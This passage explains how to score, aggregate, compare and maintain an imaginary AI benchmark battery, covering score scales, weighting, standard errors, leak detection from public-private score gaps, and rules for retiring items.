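Programs can grade three of the four families in the imaginary battery. Tests grade the code, a matcher or Lean grades the mathematics, and a formula scores the forecasts. For factual questions, a program can first accept exact matches, and a judge then decides whether each remaining answer matches the key. BenchBench's rubric judge, by contrast, could give partial credit.

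Suppose the program settles 70 of the 120 private factual answers and the judge grades the other 50. If the judge errs 4% of the time, as the best judge in Yan and colleagues' tests did, it will misgrade about two. Under a scoring rule that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, accepting two wrong answers would raise the family's score by 3.3 points. NAAIMES recommends validating automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. Each system has only 50 judged answers, so people could recheck all of them.

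### Four scores on different scales

Each family has its own score:

- **Mathematics and code:** 100 × items passed / all items
- **Facts:** 100 × (correct − wrong) / all items
- **Forecasts:** 100 × (1 − Brier score / reference Brier score)

The reference forecast gives every question the same probability, using no information about the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a similar comparison because such a forecast can score well when most outcomes are the same. If 5% of events happen, always answering 5% gives a Brier score of 0.0475. In the imaginary battery, 40% of earlier questions ended in Yes, so the reference forecast is 40%. The same share of the new questions ends in Yes, so the reference Brier score is 0.24.

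Dividing by the reference score slightly weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities, because the divisor also depends on the outcomes. If the battery had only one question, a forecaster who believed the probability was 50% would do best to answer 31%. With 120 questions, the best answer is 49.8%, so the problem almost disappears.

Two systems take the private part and get these results:

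| Family | System X | Score | System Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 passed | 75 | 78 passed | 65 |
| Code | 84 passed | 70 | 78 passed | 65 |
| Facts | 72 correct, 42 wrong, 6 declined | 25 | 66 correct, 18 wrong, 36 declined | 40 |
| Forecasts | Brier score 0.192 | 20 | Brier score 0.168 | 30 |

A plain average of the four scores gives X 47.5 and Y 50.0, but Y's lead depends on the choice of scales. The evaluator could have reported the forecasts on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). X would then score 56.2 and Y 59.0, cutting Y's lead on forecasts from 10 points to 2.8. Rescaling the factual score to run from 0 to 100 instead of −100 to 100 would halve Y's lead on that score to 7.5 points. With both changes, the same answers would put X ahead on the average by 1.2 points.

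The same problem affects averages of ordinary benchmarks. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that leading models' scores run from about 0.5 to 0.8 on GPQA but from 0.4 to 0.99 on HumanEval. In a raw average, the benchmark with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking, even if nobody intended that.

### Standardizing the scores

One remedy is to measure each score against a panel of other models. The evaluator subtracts the panel's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the panel's average in every family.

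| Family | Panel average | Standard deviation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Code | 60 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Facts | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Forecasts | 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Average | | | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Y leads by 0.06, but that result depends on which ten models are in the panel. Adding two models that each score −33 on forecasts doubles the standard deviation for forecasts to 20, which cuts Y's advantage there from 1.0 to 0.5. If the spreads in the other families stay the same, X then leads by 0.06.

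Ranking the systems within each family avoids differences in scale, but *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that ranks ignore the distances between models. X and Y each win two families, so ranks would produce a tie however large or small the wins were.

Fixed reference points are more stable than a panel. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each score s as

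(s − f) / (h − f),

where f is a lower reference score and h an upper one. For this battery, a natural lower reference is a system that shows no ability: it fails every mathematics and code item, declines every factual question and forecasts 40% every time. It scores 0 in all four families. The upper reference is a perfect score of 100, except in forecasting, where nobody has perfect foresight. There the evaluator uses a group of professional forecasters, who score 40. On the new scale X's forecasts earn 50 and Y's earn 75.

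A system that beat the professionals would score above 100, and the Beam developers keep such scores. Artificial Analysis instead limits the range when it converts the chess-style rating from AA-Briefcase, one of its tests, for its overall index. Ratings of 500 or below become 0, and ratings of 2,500 or above become 1. These limits stop one extreme result from dominating the total, but they also hide any progress beyond them. With or without limits, the references have to stay fixed within a version. The Beam developers raised theirs as models improved, and they warn that totals are comparable only when they use the same references.

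### A profile with a declared total

Fixed references make the scores easier to interpret, but they don't determine how much each family should count. The second remedy is to publish all four scores, along with a total whose weights the evaluator declared before the test. The table compares equal weights with weights for an organization that mainly needs mathematics and code.

| Family | X | Y | Equal weights | Technical weights |
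|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75 | 65 | 25% | 40% |
| Code | 70 | 65 | 25% | 40% |
| Facts | 25 | 40 | 25% | 10% |
| Forecasts | 50 | 75 | 25% | 10% |

With equal weights, Y leads by 61.3 to 55.0. With technical weights, X leads by 65.5 to 63.5. If the evaluator splits the weight equally within each pair of families, Y leads until mathematics and code together carry about 73% of the total weight. Publishing that threshold would help readers more than publishing either total score, because they could compare it with their own needs.

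Longer rankings can be less sensitive to weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, averages nine measures. Language models judge six of them, so the judges account for two-thirds of the score. Reducing that share to half hardly changed the order of 13 models (rank correlation 0.974), although two models with close scores could still swap places at that correlation.

A total score can also hide very uneven abilities. Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on Artificial Analysis' index, which weights four categories equally. The model's category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

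### Comparing the systems item by item

X and Y took the same items, so the evaluator can compare them on each one. In mathematics, both solved 68 items, only X solved 22, only Y solved 10, and neither solved 20. The gap between their scores depends only on the 32 items that just one of them solved, and its standard error is 4.6 points. If X and Y had each taken a different set of 120 items, the standard error would have been 5.9 points.

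The table applies the same method to the other families. The forecasting row assumes that the questions are independent and that the difference between the two systems' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions.

| | X minus Y | Standard error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +10.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Code | +5.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Facts | −15.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Forecasts | −25.0 | 11.4 | 2.2 |
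| Total, equal weights | −6.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Total, technical weights | +2.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Neither total separates the systems reliably, and neither do the family gaps, though three of them look more convincing. An evaluator who tests four families has about a 17% chance of finding at least one gap of two or more standard errors even if the systems are equally good. Keeping that risk at 5% requires a threshold of about 2.5 standard errors, and none of the four gaps is that large.

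The problem grows with the number of systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore analyzes all the systems in one statistical model instead of testing each pair separately.

### Running each item several times

Running the same items again is often the easiest way to get a clearer result. Wang separates two kinds of noise. *Data noise* comes from which items the designer chose, and *prediction noise* comes from a model answering the same item differently on different attempts. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, but that is usually the larger of the two. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, data noise was typically less than half of prediction noise.

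If the error from the items were exactly half the error from the answers in the imaginary battery, the two would be 2.1 and 4.1 points in mathematics, which combine to 4.6. Five runs would cut the error from the answers to 1.8 points, and the combined error to √(2.1² + 1.8²), or about 2.8. If X kept its ten-point lead, that lead would be 3.6 standard errors, enough to pass the stricter test.

Pairing and repetition work best together. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap is 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one alone, and between 2 and 4 with both.

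Running 120 items five times gives 600 scores, but the five scores for each item are not independent. An evaluator who treated them as independent would report an error of 2.1 points instead of 2.8. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work in which the correctly calculated error was more than three times the usual one. Averaging each item's scores before calculating the error across items avoids this mistake.

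Repetition helps less with forecasts, because much of the luck comes from the events being forecast. The evaluator therefore needs more forecasting questions, spread over several rounds. Paleka and colleagues also recommend publishing the logarithmic score and calibration with the Brier score, because each is sensitive to different mistakes.

### How large a public-private gap is evidence of a leak?

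A system that has memorized public answers should score higher on the public part than on the private one. But the two scores will also differ by chance. If accuracy is 60% on both 80 public and 480 private items, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/80 + 1/480)) = 0.059,

or 5.9 points. A gap of less than about 12 points is therefore inconclusive.

The calculation needs two corrections. First, forecasts have no pass rate, so they don't belong in this test. Dropping them leaves 60 public and 360 private items, which raises the error to 6.8 points. Second, the public and private parts have the same mix of difficulty, which removes one source of random variation. For a system that solves 90% of the easy items, 65% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones, this brings the error back to 6.0 points.

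Only a large leak would produce a gap of 12 points. To produce it, a system that can solve 60% of the items unaided would have to know the answers to about 30% of the public ones. For a gap of five points to equal two standard errors, each part would need about 770 items, nearly twice as many as the whole battery contains.

Even a large gap may arise only because the public items are easier. The evaluator can check this by looking at other systems' gaps. If all the systems score about ten points higher on the public part, the public items are probably easier. If one system's gap is 20 points and the others' are close to zero, a leak is more likely.

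A small gap doesn't show that the private items are safe, since a leak of both parts would raise both scores. Comparing the private score with the score on the sealed reserve can test for such a leak. With 180 sealed and 360 private items, excluding forecasts, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points at 60% accuracy, so the private score would have to be about nine points higher than the sealed score to suggest a leak.

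### What published benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks lack much of this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess their *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

| What the review found | What the imaginary battery does |
|---|---|
| Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | Publishes a standard error for every gap |
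| 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | Defines success separately for each family |
| 27.0% relied partly on whatever items were easily available, and another 12.3% relied on them entirely | Sets quotas for topics and difficulty, then divides the items at random |
| Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks | Has the same weakness, and lists it among the limits |
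| Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity | Needs a separate study |

Easily available items can distort a result in ways that adding more of them won't fix. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, whose writers choose numbers that suit an exam without calculators. A model's score on such problems may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. Its categories also involve judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even if the 16.0% figure is off by several points, most designers ranked models without estimating the error.

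The last row of the table is the hardest to fix because the battery's own results can't supply the evidence. The evaluator could ask several research organizations to collect 100 real questions whose answers they later learned, then give those questions to X and Y. If Y didn't give fewer wrong answers than X despite its better factual score, the organizations would have little reason to rely on that score.

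Results should also be compared with human experts' scores and a do-nothing baseline. Both comparisons are in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the published form of Zhu and colleagues' checklist. Here the lower-reference system can serve as the do-nothing baseline, and if it scored anything other than 0, the grader would be faulty.

### Retiring and replacing items

The evaluator should write the rules for retiring items before the first test. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models do well, and that a benchmark's developers may want to protect their earlier work. They distinguish partial retirement, which repairs or replaces some items, from full retirement. Partial retirement may be enough for leaks and scattered errors, but a task that no longer matters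 usually calls for full retirement.

The imaginary battery uses these rules:

1. **Faulty items.** Repair or remove them at once, rescore the saved responses of every system, and publish a new minor version.
2. **Leaked items.** Retire an item when its answer appears online or a system recites it. Replace it with a sealed item from the same family and difficulty band.
3. **Easy items.** Once a year, replace items that the five best systems solve in every run, except for a fixed group that links one version to the next.
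4. **Unsolved items.** Audit an item that every system fails, and keep it if it is sound.
5. **Forecasts.** Replace them every round. If a question becomes impossible to settle, void it for every system.
6. **Whole families.** Stop using a family for the ranking when its five best systems are statistically inseparable and close to the maximum score.
7. **Publication.** Release retired items with their keys and all saved responses, and announce the change wherever the benchmark first appeared.

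The sixth rule has two conditions because Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from *stagnation*, in which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart but still far from the ceiling. A stagnant test may become useful again when models improve, as FrontierMath Erdős could if later systems solve more of its conjectures.

An evaluator can drop a family from the ranking and still run it. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September because models had saturated it, but still reports the scores separately. In the same update, it raised the share of the index based on held-out material from 20% to 40%.

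If the evaluator retires 10% of the 360 private non-forecast items each quarter, it needs 36 replacements, which would use up the sealed reserve of 180 items in 15 months. The evaluator therefore has to write 36 new items a quarter, pilot them in the same way, and add them to the reserve as it takes older ones out.

Each revision also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Artificial Analysis' index went through nine versions between January and November 2026. When the company replaced several tests in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had become worse. A change of graders in August raised scores only slightly and left the order mostly the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

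If newly added items are harder and older models aren't rerun on them, the older models' averages will look too good. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a LiveCodeBench results table with 72 models and 1,055 problems. Only 88.8% of its cells are filled, because the older models took earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems.

The evaluator should rerun older systems on each new version where it can. To compare against systems that are no longer available, it can keep 30 private items unchanged in each family except forecasts and use only those 90. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error at 60% accuracy would be 5.2 points, so only gaps of more than about ten points would be meaningful. These linking items stay in use the longest and have the most time to leak, so the evaluator should replace a third of them with each version.
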